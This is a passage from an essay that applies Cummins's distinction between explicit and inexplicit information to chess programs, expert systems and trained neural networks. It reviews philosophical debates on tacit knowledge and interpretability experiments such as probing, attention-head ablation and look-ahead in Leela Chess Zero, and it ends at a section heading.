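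The LISP code was in the computer's memory too. A LISP program consists of lists, which LISP also uses for data, so another routine could in principle have inspected the code, but MYCIN had no routine that could turn it into an explanation. The stored rules were explicit for MYCIN because it could use them for something besides carrying them out. Cummins says in a footnote that the distinction matters in expert systems only if the system is meant to alter its own rules. MYCIN's developers found that it also matters if the system is meant to explain its reasoning.

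### Early queen moves by instruction

This version of CHESS contains the instruction IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN. Suppose that CHESS counts the moves and that "early" means before move 10. On move 4, the instruction compares the stored 4 with 10. Because 4 is lower, control passes to a routine that picks a legal queen move and plays it. CHESS has tokens for the move number and the position of every piece, but none that means "the queen should come out early", and it cannot consider whether that is good advice.

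For Cummins, CHESS represents this rule only in the "degenerate sense" in which a rubber band represents the rule IF PULLED THEN STRETCH. CHESS executes the rule and so is disposed to bring out its queen, as the band is disposed to stretch. CHESS does, however, represent the position of the pieces. After each of the opponent's moves, it executes an instruction to update its record of the position, which it can then use in choosing a move. Cummins denies that CHESS believes the queen rule, because it can neither reason from the rule nor revise it in light of evidence. He thinks that the programmer "certainly believed it", which is likely, though someone might also write such a rule to give beginners an easy opponent.

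The rubber band example supports Cummins's claim that CHESS does not represent its rule, but it is a problem for his other claim, that CHESS has the rule's content as information. If CHESS has information because it executes a rule, and a rubber band also executes a rule, then the band has information about stretching, and everything else that behaves regularly has information too. The example of the stone on the hillside raised the same problem for information in the surroundings.

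*Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* (Aizawa, 1994) draws a distinction that partly meets it. A rule *describes* a device if it correctly states what the device does, and *governs* the device if it also helps cause that behaviour. One example is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The symbols may stand for numbers, and the machine's instructions govern what it does with them, but nothing on the tape represents the instructions. Among the versions of CHESS, "bring the queen out early" roughly describes how they all play against strong opponents, but it governs only this one. The programmer can fix this version by deleting a line that the others do not have.

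Aizawa's distinction does not exclude the rubber band, however, because he allows that laws, as well as instructions, can govern, and a band's elasticity is surely part of what makes it stretch. A better way to separate CHESS from the band is by what each responds to. If a fault changes the stored move number from 4 to 40, CHESS will leave its queen on its starting square, although the game has only just begun. Its rule responds to what CHESS represents about the game, which may be wrong, whereas the band responds to the pull itself, without a representation that could be wrong. Cummins points out that CHESS represents the state of the game, but does not use this to limit which executed rules carry information. With that limit, his claim covers CHESS and FIXIT but not rubber bands.

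### Why Cummins rejects "procedural knowledge"

People often reply that CHESS has procedural knowledge of its queen rule. Cummins admits that ordinary speech partly supports them, since we say that people and other thinking systems know how to do things even when they represent no rule, though nobody says that a rubber band knows how to stretch. He reserves "procedural knowledge" for a rule like FIXIT's when the system has it in memory. Once a rule is only an instruction, he says, it "ceases to be knowledge". It follows that a program can diagnose faults or play chess without knowing the sorts of things repairers and chess players know.

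This is partly a dispute about a word that is sometimes used more loosely. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of "weak" knowledge of a rule, which requires only that a system's behaviour match the rule. In that sense CHESS knows its queen rule, but the rubber band also knows how to stretch, and any version of CHESS whose play matched the rule would know it equally well. A programmer looking for the fault would learn more from Cummins's vocabulary.

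It fits human experts less well. Cummins says that experts "just execute" the plug rule. If so, by his own account they do not know it, and an experienced repairer might know less about plugs than a novice. Yet most repairers could say that they check the plug first, which suggests that they also represent the rule.

The doctors who worked on MYCIN were somewhere in between. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that it was useless to ask them to say everything they knew. When the developers discussed difficult patients with them and asked them to justify particular decisions, the doctors gave rules one at a time, and could then easily criticise the written versions. They may have been executing rules that they did not represent, and inferred them from their own decisions. Or they may have had the rules in memory and needed a particular case to recall them. Interviews cannot show which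 is true, and nobody can read a doctor's instructions to find out.

### The copy of the program on the disk

An obvious objection is that CHESS does represent its queen rule. On an ordinary computer, the program is a file on a disk, and one line of the file is the rule. That line is a physical token inside the machine with exactly the right content, and the machine reads it.

Cummins replies that CHESS does not read its own program file. The reader is usually an *interpreter*, a program that takes the lines of another program one at a time and carries them out. The interpreter reads the line about the queen, looks up the move number, makes the comparison and starts the routine for moving the queen. The file is therefore a database for the interpreter. CHESS's own database holds the move number and the position, and none of its instructions opens the program file. If engineers *hardwire* CHESS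 by building circuits that do the same work, there is no file, and the program is "merely 'embodied'" in the machine.

The strongest defenders of mental symbols accept much of this. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper by Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, argued that a mind that works by manipulating symbols need not have explicit rules. A computer must explicitly represent the data it transforms, but its whole program can be hardwired if the program never needs to examine or modify itself. Fodor and Pylyshyn also pointed out that one Turing machine can simulate another by reading a complete description of it, while the simulated machine may contain no description of its own rules. The interpreter and CHESS are related in much the same way.

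Fodor and Pylyshyn add that at least some causes of rule-following must be implicit, and they trace the argument to a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. In it, a tortoise accepts some premises but will not draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down a further premise, that anyone who accepts those premises must accept the conclusion. The tortoise accepts that one too, then asks for another premise about the longer list. It never reaches the conclusion, because each new premise also has to be applied. A computer that had to look up a stored rule before every step would be in the same position, since looking up a rule and applying it are also steps. Every computer must therefore do some things without first reading a rule for doing them, so executing a rule cannot always involve representing it. This does not establish that the queen rule is executed without being represented.

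### Skokowski's objection

Skokowski (1994), in *Can computers carry content 'inexplicitly'?*, argues that the chess-playing device Cummins describes cannot exist. In Cummins's account, a computer interprets the explicit rules in a program and implements them to form a chess player, which then executes the rules without representing them. Skokowski objects that interpreting and implementing the program produce explicit representations of the content that is supposed to be inexplicit. He concludes that executing a rule is not grounds for crediting a computer with inexplicit content. He also finds no help for Cummins in John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in the language by following a rulebook.

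The objection is serious when the computer uses an interpreter. To carry out the line about the queen, the interpreter has to load it into memory, separate the condition from the action, and use both. At that moment the computer contains a token that means "if it is early, deploy the queen", and the token helps cause the queen's move. If the system is the whole computer, the rule is explicit. Cummins's position therefore depends on treating CHESS as a separate system from its interpreter, although both run on the same hardware.

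There are good reasons to distinguish the chess program from the computer that runs it. An interpreter may run both a chess program and a payroll program, but nobody would say that the chess program represents the tax rates. Skokowski could answer that the tax rates don't affect the chess, whereas the token for the queen rule does. But CHESS still cannot use that token as MYCIN used its diagnostic rules. It cannot cite the rule to explain a move or compare the rule with the games it has lost. It therefore seems correct to say that the computer represents the rule even though the chess program running on it does not.

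Suppose that CHESS is hardwired. One circuit holds the move number, and a second turns on when that number is below 10. A wire runs from the second circuit to a third, which selects the piece to move, and a signal on the wire makes it select the queen. The wire replaces the instruction, so there is no line of text to fetch or interpret. A critic could fairly say that the signal means "move the queen now", which would make it a token of the kind Cummins stipulated that CHESS lacks. But the signal does not mean that the queen should move whenever the move number is below 10. The machine follows that general rule because of where the wire runs, and no part of the machine reads where the wire runs.

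Skokowski's objection does not apply to this hardwired machine. The objection is about implementation as well as interpretation, so someone might argue that the engineers turned the wire into a representation of the rule when they built the circuit. But Dennett's definition of an explicit representation requires a mechanism that reads it, and the wire only passes a signal along. If passing a signal were enough, whatever makes a rubber band stretch would be an explicit representation of the rule for stretching. The hardwired case is therefore enough to show that a system can execute a rule that no token in it represents, although most real chess programs run from stored copies, as Skokowski's objection assumes.

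### Whether rules are enough

In his conclusion, Cummins says that explaining something by any of his three types of inexplicit information is "always explanation by appeal to rules executed". Shortly afterwards he says that such information depends on the rules a system executes "and the environment the system operates in". These statements do not fit together easily. The visitor who followed the same directions to his house in two towns reached different corners, so an explanation of where she ended up has to mention the streets as well as the directions.

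Even the circuit tester depends on its surroundings to some extent. In the workshop where 80% of the appliances had good power supplies, an appliance that reached the capacitor step had a good supply with a probability of about 0.99. Suppose the same tester moves to a workshop where only 20% of the supplies are good, and its test still passes 5% of the bad ones:

P(good supply, given the capacitor step) = (0.20 × 1) / (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.20 / 0.24 ≈ 0.83

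The program has the same steps in the same order, but reaching the capacitor step is now weaker evidence that the supply is good. About one in six appliances that reach that step has a bad supply, compared with about one in eighty before.

The conflict largely disappears if Cummins meant the first statement as a contrast. He goes on to say that explaining what a system does by the rules it executes is quite different from explaining it by the knowledge the system has stored. On this reading, he was denying that the explanation cites a token with the relevant content, not that it must also cite the surroundings.

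"Always" is still too strong if it means that every case must involve an executed rule. Webb's robot cricket favours songs at 4.7 kilohertz partly because its microphones are 18 millimetres apart, and that distance is not an instruction the robot executes. Cummins could call any physical arrangement that affects behaviour an executed rule, but then a rubber band would count as executing rules too. It would be better to give up "always" and allow that some inexplicit information depends on how a system is built, whether or not that amounts to a program. This matters for neural networks because people disagree about whether a trained network executes a program.

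## The argument over whether trained weights are a program or a memory

When CHESS plays, it keeps its record of the position in a database and its queen rule in a program. Cummins counts the rule as inexplicit because CHESS consults its database but never reads its program. A trained network has only activations and weights, with no list of instructions or separate database. Applying Cummins's distinctions to a network therefore requires deciding whether its weights are more like the program or more like the database.

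### The case for a program

Smolensky (1988), who described the network that follows Ohm's law, compared weights to a program. Activation spreads from a network's input units along its connections to its output units, and the weights determine which output each input produces. In this sense, Smolensky wrote, they "play the role of the program in a conventional computer". He thought much of the appeal of such networks was that many of them program themselves.

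The comparison suits a language model, which is a large network trained to predict the next word of a text. Its weights are a long file of numbers. To answer a question, ordinary software loads the file, turns the words of the question into activations, and then multiplies and adds, layer by layer, until it has a score for every possible next word. The software reads the weights, much as an interpreter reads CHESS's program file, but the network itself does not, because its units pass each other only activations and no unit receives information about the strength of connections elsewhere. On this view, activations are the only candidates for tokens in a network, and any information held only in the weights is inexplicit.

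### Facts in the weights

Just before making this comparison, Smolensky remarked that people usually regard the weights as encoding the system's knowledge. This view is awkward for Cummins, who says that a rule stops being knowledge once it is only an instruction, but the view is hard to deny. A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" learned this fact in training, and between questions the fact exists only in the weights. A programmer would normally put the tower's location in a database. If a network's weights hold both its facts and its ways of using them, the separation Cummins relied on seems to disappear.

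A very small network shows how the same weights can fit both descriptions. Suppose it has one input unit for the Eiffel Tower, with a weight of 1, and one for the Brandenburg Gate, with a weight of −1. An output above zero means Paris, and one below zero means Berlin. Someone could call the weights a table with two entries or the part of a program that specifies what to multiply by, and the arithmetic is the same either way. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* cites work by Mor Geva and colleagues, who treat certain layers of real language models as tables, or "key-value memories". The activation pattern for the Space Needle, for example, acts as a key, and the layer returns another pattern that holds some of the tower's properties, such as its location.

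However, storing facts does not by itself make weights a database. A programmer could write the instruction IF ASKED WHERE THE EIFFEL TOWER IS THEN PRINT "PARIS", and a program with that line would have the fact only in the way CHESS has its queen rule. MYCIN kept its diagnostic rules as data. Since both facts and rules can be stored as either instructions or data, the objection has to depend on how the system uses what it stores. MYCIN's rules were explicit because it could cite them as well as carry them out.

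A language model may also use the Eiffel Tower's location in several ways, for example to recommend a nearby hotel or to say which language the ticket sellers speak. Running its weights produces a pattern of activation that later layers can use. If that pattern means "Paris", it is a token, but the model constructed it only when the question came. Cummins's first version of CHESS likewise constructed the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN only during play, and he counted that goal as an ordinary token. By the same reasoning, a model may represent the tower's location explicitly while answering a question about the tower, and have it only as inexplicit information at other times.

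### Turning a fraction upside down

Even if a network's weights resemble a program, the network might not execute one in the way a computer does. In his dissertation *The Role of Programs in Connectionist Explanations of Cognition* (2003), the philosopher Martin Roth argued that some networks do execute programs. (Philosophers use "connectionist" to describe neural networks and theories of mind based on them.) Roth held that a machine executes a program if it preserves the program's functional structure, which is the way smaller operations make up the larger one, including what they would do with other inputs. The machine's causes and effects need not follow the order of the program's steps, as people had generally assumed they must. A network can preserve the structure "geometrically", without taking the steps one by one.

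Smolensky's tensor product representations show how that could happen. They assign a vector (a list of numbers, such as the activations of a group of units) to each item in a structure and to each role an item can play. The method multiplies every number in an item's vector by every number in its role's vector, then adds up the results for all the items. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example of the fraction 3/7, in which 3 is the numerator and 7 is the denominator. In a simplified version, each item is a single number, the numerator's role is (1, 1), and the denominator's role is (1, −1). The 3 then contributes (3, 3) and the 7 contributes (7, −7), so two units with activations of 10 and −4 represent the whole fraction. Neither activation is 3 or 7, but half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 7.

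Now take a program that turns fractions upside down. It reads the numerator, reads the denominator, writes the old denominator on top, and writes the old numerator underneath. The result for 3/7 is 7/3, which has activations of 10 and 4. A network can get from one to the other in a single step:

new first activation = 1 × first + 0 × second

new second activation = 0 × first − 1 × second

These four weights work for every fraction. *Compositional Distributional Cognition* (2016) describes the same approach for more complicated structures, such as the tree of phrases in a sentence. A grid of weights can carry out each basic operation on a tree, and multiplying and adding these grids gives a single grid for the whole function.

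Roth holds that the program explains what such a network can do because it shows how simpler abilities combine to produce the complex one. He treats the particular causes inside the network as incidental, and any arrangement that realises the program's functional structure counts as executing it. If he is right, networks can have information because they execute a rule, just as Cummins says CHESS does.

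Control-implicit information does not carry over to networks so easily. The circuit tester had information about the power supply because it had reached a certain step, whereas the fraction network is never at a stage where it has read the numerator but not the denominator. A network with many layers does have stages, but one layer may do the work of several steps. Repairs also differ, since a programmer can make the program double the new numerator by changing one line, while someone working on the network has to change all four weights, from 1, 0, 0 and −1 to 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. Someone who knew which program the network executes would still not know from that which weight to adjust.

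Roth's standard also seems too loose. A program that inverts a fraction three times gives the same result as one that inverts it once, and the two programs correspond to exactly the same weights, because multiplying by −1 three times is the same as multiplying by −1 once. By Roth's standard, the network appears to execute both. He could say that the shorter program is the better description, but that would justify preferring a description without establishing anything about the network.

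*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that explaining something as a computation is one way of explaining what causes it. Such an explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different and, at least in principle, manipulate the result. By that standard, the claim that a network reads the numerator first has to imply what would happen if someone interfered with the reading, but the fraction network has no separate reading to interfere with. This stricter standard is more useful for predicting or repairing a network.

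### Computing without a program

*Connectionist Computation* (Piccinini, 2007) starts from three claims that cannot all be true: typical neural networks compute, computing requires executing a program, and neural networks do not execute programs. Piccinini rejects the second. In a blog post with the same title, he gives Roth as an example of someone who keeps the first two and rejects the third.

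The pocket calculator makes his choice plausible, since it adds without a list of instructions for adding. In *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't*, Piccinini points out that a digital computer is itself a large network of logic gates, simple circuits such as one that turns on only when both its inputs are on. The parts of a machine that executes programs therefore don't execute programs themselves. He adds that some neural networks compute in a non-classical way, while others, which may well include brains, do not compute at all.

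Cummins wrote that explaining something by inexplicit information always means appealing to rules that the system executes. Piccinini's view seems to conflict with this, but Cummins used "execute" broadly enough to cover a hardwired CHESS, whose program is only embodied in its circuits. If executing a program requires a stored list of instructions, the hardwired CHESS computes its moves without executing anything. Neither description requires any part of the machine to read the queen rule, so the information in a network's weights can be inexplicit whether Roth or Piccinini is right. Piccinini's view is a bigger problem for Cummins's remark that programs largely specify the inexplicit information behind human thought. If brains do not compute, people may still have such information, but they have it because of how their brains are built.

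The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson make the more radical suggestion that a network could work with sentence-like representations without following any exact rules for them. Their example is a basketball player deciding whether to pass or shoot. The choice depends on how fast the player is running, where the other nine players are, how well each teammate is shooting, how much time remains, and so much else that nobody could complete the list even in principle. Aizawa replies that a network's units do follow exact rules, and that once each pattern of activation is assigned a meaning, those rules determine which representation follows which. Aizawa concludes that there must also be exact rules for the representations.

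Aizawa's reply is sound but incomplete, because those rules might be just an enormous list of cases. Horgan and Tienson said that a list of every possible input with its output would not count as the kind of rules that could make up a program. Whether the rules are general or just a list is a more helpful question than what to call the weights, because an experiment can provide evidence about it.

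### A hundred causes or twenty-one

The philosopher Gareth Evans worked out the distinction in a paper published in 1981, after his death. He imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "John" and "is bald". Any name can go with any predicate, so the language has 100 sentences. Suppose two speakers understand all of them. One has learned 100 axioms, one for the meaning of each whole sentence. The other has learned 21: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining a name with a predicate. The two speakers will answer every question about the 100 sentences the same way, though neither may be able to state a single axiom.

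Brain damage could reveal the difference. If a lesion destroys one axiom in the speaker with 100 separate axioms, that speaker loses one sentence. If it destroys the axiom for "John" in the speaker with 21 axioms, that speaker loses all ten sentences about John. Destroying the axiom for "is bald" also removes ten sentences, and destroying both removes 19, because "John is bald" belongs to both groups. Destroying the axiom for combining names with predicates removes all 100. The two speakers also learn differently. After hearing "Harry is bald", the speaker with 21 axioms can add an axiom for "Harry" and understand nine more sentences about him, while the other speaker has to learn each one separately.

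Evans proposed that someone tacitly knows the axiom for "John" if a single state helps to cause their understanding of all ten sentences about John. The proposal answers a challenge from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked how anyone could tell which set of rules guides a speaker when several sets fit what the speaker says and the speaker cannot state any of them. Sets of rules that fit the same behaviour can still predict different effects of damage.

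Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed to a similar pattern in human thought, which they called systematicity: a mind that can think one thing can also think others with related content. They took this as strong evidence that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought. If a network stored 100 sentences separately, nothing in its structure would require it to have all 100, and it could just as well have had 63. But a network could also work the way the speaker with 21 axioms does.

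In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a test for neural networks. A network tacitly knows a rule only if one component, which he called a causal common factor, helps produce every output that the rule covers. The inputs and outputs must also mean something, which excludes the rubber band, because its elasticity is a common cause of all its stretching but its pulls do not stand for anything. The inputs that the rule covers must also share some physical property that activates the common factor.

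The test makes the choice between program and memory clearer. A network is like a memorised list if each answer has its own cause, and like a set of rules if the answers share a few causes. Many networks may be like neither. If each weight helps to store many sentences, cutting one connection might make the network slightly worse at all 100, and then no axiom in either set would correspond to any part of the network.

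### Budding's case for language models

Davies concluded that networks of this type fail his test. A symbolic program uses the same symbol for coffee wherever it occurs, but a network's activations for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", because each word's pattern depends on its context. If the two patterns share no physical property, the same component need not process both.

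In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding argues that Davies's condition is too strict. A language model turns each word into a vector called an embedding, and words with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. She thinks it is enough for similar inputs to start close enough together that the network processes them in the same way. In many current models, the same word begins with an identical embedding in every sentence and changes with its context only in later layers, so "coffee" may meet even the strict condition at the start. Different wordings of the same thought need the weaker condition. But a network can also learn to process two neighbouring vectors differently, so closeness alone proves little, and researchers still have to find the common cause inside the network.

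Budding cites experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues as preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge. They edited a model's weights so that it placed a landmark in a different city. The edit usually changed the model's answers to reworded questions as well, and mostly left unrelated answers alone. If the model had memorised each question separately, only the answer to the question they used should have changed. Budding also mentions a later finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, which makes it doubtful that Meng's team had found where the model stores the fact.

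An edit is also weaker evidence than a lesion, because it could change many answers at once by overriding a separate cause for each. To show that the model had relied on one component all along, researchers would have to remove that component and see which answers disappeared together.

Even if the evidence is as good as Budding thinks, it supports comparing the weights to a memory at least as much as to a program. It suggests that the model uses one stored fact to answer many questions about the Eiffel Tower, as it would if the fact were a database entry. It does not show that the model combines names and predicates by a general rule, the most powerful of Evans's 21 axioms.

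Budding also uses "explicit" differently from Cummins. She says a network has knowledge explicitly, in one sense, if scientists could in principle work out what the structure carrying it means, even if they need special tools to find it. For Cummins, explicitness depends on whether the network can read the structure. Even if scientists decoded every weight in a model, the information in the weights would still be inexplicit for the model itself.

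### Whether weights represent anything

The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes a basic deep network as having learned a large set of dispositions to produce certain outputs from certain inputs. He thinks such a network is a good model of things people do automatically, and that more human-like intelligence also needs a different style of computation. If the weights provide only dispositions, it is not obvious why anyone should say they represent something.

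Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, argues that cognitive science should give up the notion of tacit representation, which he describes as resting on a close link between what a system is disposed to do and what it supposedly represents "inexplicitly". According to *Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's (2011) review of Ramsey's book, Ramsey accepts only the structured sort of representation assumed in the computational theory of mind. In another chapter, *Representation in classical computational theories*, Ramsey sets the "job description challenge", which requires anyone who says that a structure is a representation to explain how it serves as one. The small network from earlier has weights of 0.5 and 0.6, which make it turn on only when both of its inputs are on. Adding that the weights represent the rule "come on only when both inputs are on" does not seem to explain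 anything further.

Spitzer defends tacit representation with the example of a swimmer who knows how to do a flip-turn, the underwater somersault at the end of a lap. She thinks that learning the turn meant gaining information about how to do it, which the swimmer's nervous system now carries. She explicitly includes the architectures of neural networks in this account. She also accepts Dretske's requirement of a function, which a structure can acquire through evolution, learning or design. This requirement separates a network from the stone on the hillside, because training keeps changes to the weights that reduce the network's errors, while nothing has shaped the stone to make it roll.

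But Spitzer also says that a system does not use its tacit representations, which are whatever features of the system give it a certain disposition. This concedes most of Ramsey's point, because he asks what a structure does as a representation and she answers that the system never treats it as one. It is simpler to say, with Cummins, that the weights carry information without representing it.

Ramsey's complaint about explanation has less force against a network that passes Davies's test. Suppose removing one component makes a model fail every question about the Eiffel Tower and no others. Unlike the claim that a stone knows how to roll, the claim that this component carries the information about the tower does more than redescribe dispositions one by one, because it predicts which of them will disappear together.

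### The search for features

The assumption that a system must have a token for everything it knows has also influenced research on neural networks. In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that much of the research into how networks produce their outputs assumed a picture of networks that was probably false.

The research looked for *features*, such as a pattern of activation that appears when a model processes text in Arabic. A feature usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed proportion among the activations of many units. To find them, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of directions in a very long list, which in Anthropic's case had 34 million. Smith accepted that networks represent many interesting things as directions, but he objected to the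 stronger view that they represent everything this way and that each direction has one simple meaning. If that were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe a network, and some researchers had suggested making a model safe by checking the whole list for dangerous ones.

One of his worries resembles Evans's example. If a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes, an autoencoder with room for more directions might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". This longer list would omit the fact that the network treats colour and shape separately. A reader would think that the network had memorised nine cases, just as someone might credit Evans's second speaker with 100 axioms.

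Smith's main argument came from Dennett's notion of tacit representation. A chess-playing system might look up a stored rule for how a knight moves, but if applying every rule required a further rule, the lookups would never end, as in Carroll's dialogue about the tortoise. At some point the system must have mechanisms that produce legal knight moves without consulting a rule. Smith suggested that in many networks these mechanisms come first and features are sometimes their by-products. On this view, saying that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" leaves most of the explanation still to be given, because the feature might respond only to the alphabet or might also depend on grammar.

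Smith also used AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a trained network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a very deep search found that the positions following it were better on average. Smith said that, in that case, no part smaller than the whole system may represent its reasons. Two facts weaken this objection to the effort to find features. AlphaZero's search keeps a running score for each move, so its preference is explicit even though the reasons are spread over many positions, and programmers wrote the search by hand, outside the network. Smith acknowledged that the decision itself probably has to be explicit and that he would be surprised to find such a search inside a language model's weights. He offered AlphaZero only as proof that a system can act on reasons it does not represent.

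When Smith later reviewed his essay, he thought he should have been bolder and called the strong view wrong. He put the regress more simply, arguing that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, something must still explain how the feature understands it. He now thought this had probably always been fatal to the idea that every feature has a simple meaning. He was less dismissive of a more modest view, in which a network works mainly with directions that may mean nothing to a human reader, though he was still sceptical of it. By then, he said, many researchers had moved away from the strong view and were using autoencoders to explore and debug models, no longer expecting a complete inventory of features.

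The regress argument proves only that a network cannot represent everything it relies on. The same is true of a digital computer, yet a computer can store nearly all of its knowledge in a database. The unrepresented part of a network's knowledge could be anything from a few elementary operations to nearly all of it, and philosophical argument alone cannot determine how large that part is.

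## Experiments that look inside trained networks

Researchers can study tokens more directly in a network than in a doctor or a cricket, because they can read and change every activation and weight. Their three main methods give different kinds of evidence about which information has a token.

### Reading activations and changing them

*Probing* tests whether a network's activations carry a particular piece of information about the input, such as whether a square on a chessboard is empty. A researcher runs the network on thousands of inputs, records the activations, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict that information from them. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry the information. In an *intervention*, the researcher changes or removes part of the network and observes the effect on the output. The third method is to analyse the weights, often by splitting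 them into parts with simpler functions.

An observer may be able to decode content that the network never uses. The two units that represented the fraction 3/7 had activations of 10 and −4, and a probe that takes half their sum will always recover the numerator, here 3. Suppose the rest of the network only has to output the numerator plus the denominator, which is just the first activation, 10. If someone changes the −4 to 4, the probe's reading changes from 3 to 7, but the network still outputs 10. The numerator is therefore not an explicit representation for this network.

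An intervention used alone can also mislead. Cutting the wire in the hardwired CHESS would stop its early queen moves, although the wire is not a token of the queen rule. The best evidence for a token comes from combining the two methods, when a probe can read the content and changing what the probe reads changes the output as one would expect from that content.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer network on 94 million chess games written as lists of moves. They never gave it the board position, but probes could read from its activations which piece stood on each square. The researchers then used the probes to edit the activations as if a piece had moved or vanished. The edits succeeded 88% of the time, judged by the probability the network then gave to legal moves. Cummins assumed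 that CHESS had tokens for the position, and this network seems to have acquired them in training. The probes were most accurate in the later layers, but the edits worked best in earlier ones, so the place where content is easiest to read is not necessarily where the network relies on it.

### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a trained network with a hand-written search. The network plays well even without the search. The network is a *transformer*, the type used in most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares. Each layer has *attention heads*, which move information between squares, and a *feed-forward* part, which processes each square separately.

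Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the network works out later moves before it chooses the first one. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move before White moves the knight.

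The researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered which move was best. They ran the network on the altered position and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original. When they copied the layer 10 activations for the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example), the odds of the correct first move fell, on average, by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying those for the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, would lower 50% only to about 37%.

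They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers as the ones in this head, and setting a single one of them to zero would reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted where the later move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself.

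The later move therefore has a token, which a probe can read and another part of the network uses to choose the first move. The network constructs this token at run time, just as the first version of CHESS constructed the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN.

Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that mostly link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops, and 29 for rooks. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the odds of the correct move fell sharply when they cut the links leading out of the later move's square in the heads for that piece. They found no activation that meant "rooks move in straight lines". The heads link the right squares because of their weights, which is roughly what one would expect from Smith's regress argument. But some of the information about how pieces move is in the input, because the programmers had labelled each square with the squares that some piece could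 reach from it.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the study of the same network to the seventh move of a line, counting both players' moves. Probes for that move did poorly, but better than probes on an untrained network. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it had tokens for both. Probes could partly decode the opponent's replies, but changing the activations on their squares had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. There is not yet good evidence that the network uses the information about replies that an observer can decode.

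### Winning moves that the network gives up

A network can contain a token of the winning move and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read each layer of Leela's network as if it were the last, which gives the move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. In 87% of these, the winning line involved a sacrifice. The look-ahead still worked, since a probe could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

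The last few layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. An opponent could fairly say that this network "thinks it should avoid sacrifices", and could use the remark much as Dennett's designer used his about the queen.

Sandmann and colleagues measured safety with formulas from another chess program and calculated their adjustment from them. The adjustment's success shows that changing the activations in this direction changes the move, but the network may have no token of its own for safety. In 63% of the puzzles, the winning move was still ahead just before the last feed-forward part, so the weights there probably do much to turn the network away from it, though the researchers could not describe exactly how.

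The mistake resembles that of the version of CHESS that applied middle-game scores to the opening. Safe play is usually right in the games the network learned from, and those games probably never included positions like these puzzles. When the researchers ran the search that supplies the network's training targets on the puzzles, it gave the winning move an average of 93% of the weight, so training on such positions would have pushed the network towards that move.

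### A component that seemed to find knight forks

Maia-3 is another chess transformer, trained to imitate human players of a chosen skill level. In 2026 an independent researcher searched its smallest version, which has 5 million weights, for the part that handles knight forks, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. Removing one attention head lowered the score of a forking move by an average of 2.78 over 100 positions, enough to cut a 50% probability to about 6% if the other moves' scores stayed the same. Removing any other head in the same layer changed the score by no more than 0.14.

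The head had looked like a fork detector, but it responds to knight moves and not to forks in general. When the researcher removed it, the scores of pawn forks changed by an average of only +0.10 over 250 positions. The head raises the scores of good knight moves and lowers those of bad ones. Without it, bad knight moves that attacked something scored 0.27 higher, and bad ones that attacked nothing scored 0.78 higher. The researcher concluded that the head's main function is to suppress pointless knight moves. That is probably what it does most often, since most bad moves attack nothing, but its effect on a knight fork is more than three times as large.

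"Avoid pointless knight moves" thus partly governs how Maia-3 plays, in Aizawa's sense, because removing one attention head weakens the tendency. We don't know whether the network has a token for "pointless". The head adds its output to the activations, and that output might include a pattern meaning "this knight move achieves nothing", which later layers use. Or the head might just lower the move's score. The tests can't distinguish these possibilities because they measured only the scores, which would change in either case. The information about how knights move is easier to locate, because part of the head's attention follows a template in the shape of a knight's moves, which the network builds from patterns stored in its weights.

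### How a language model recalls a fact

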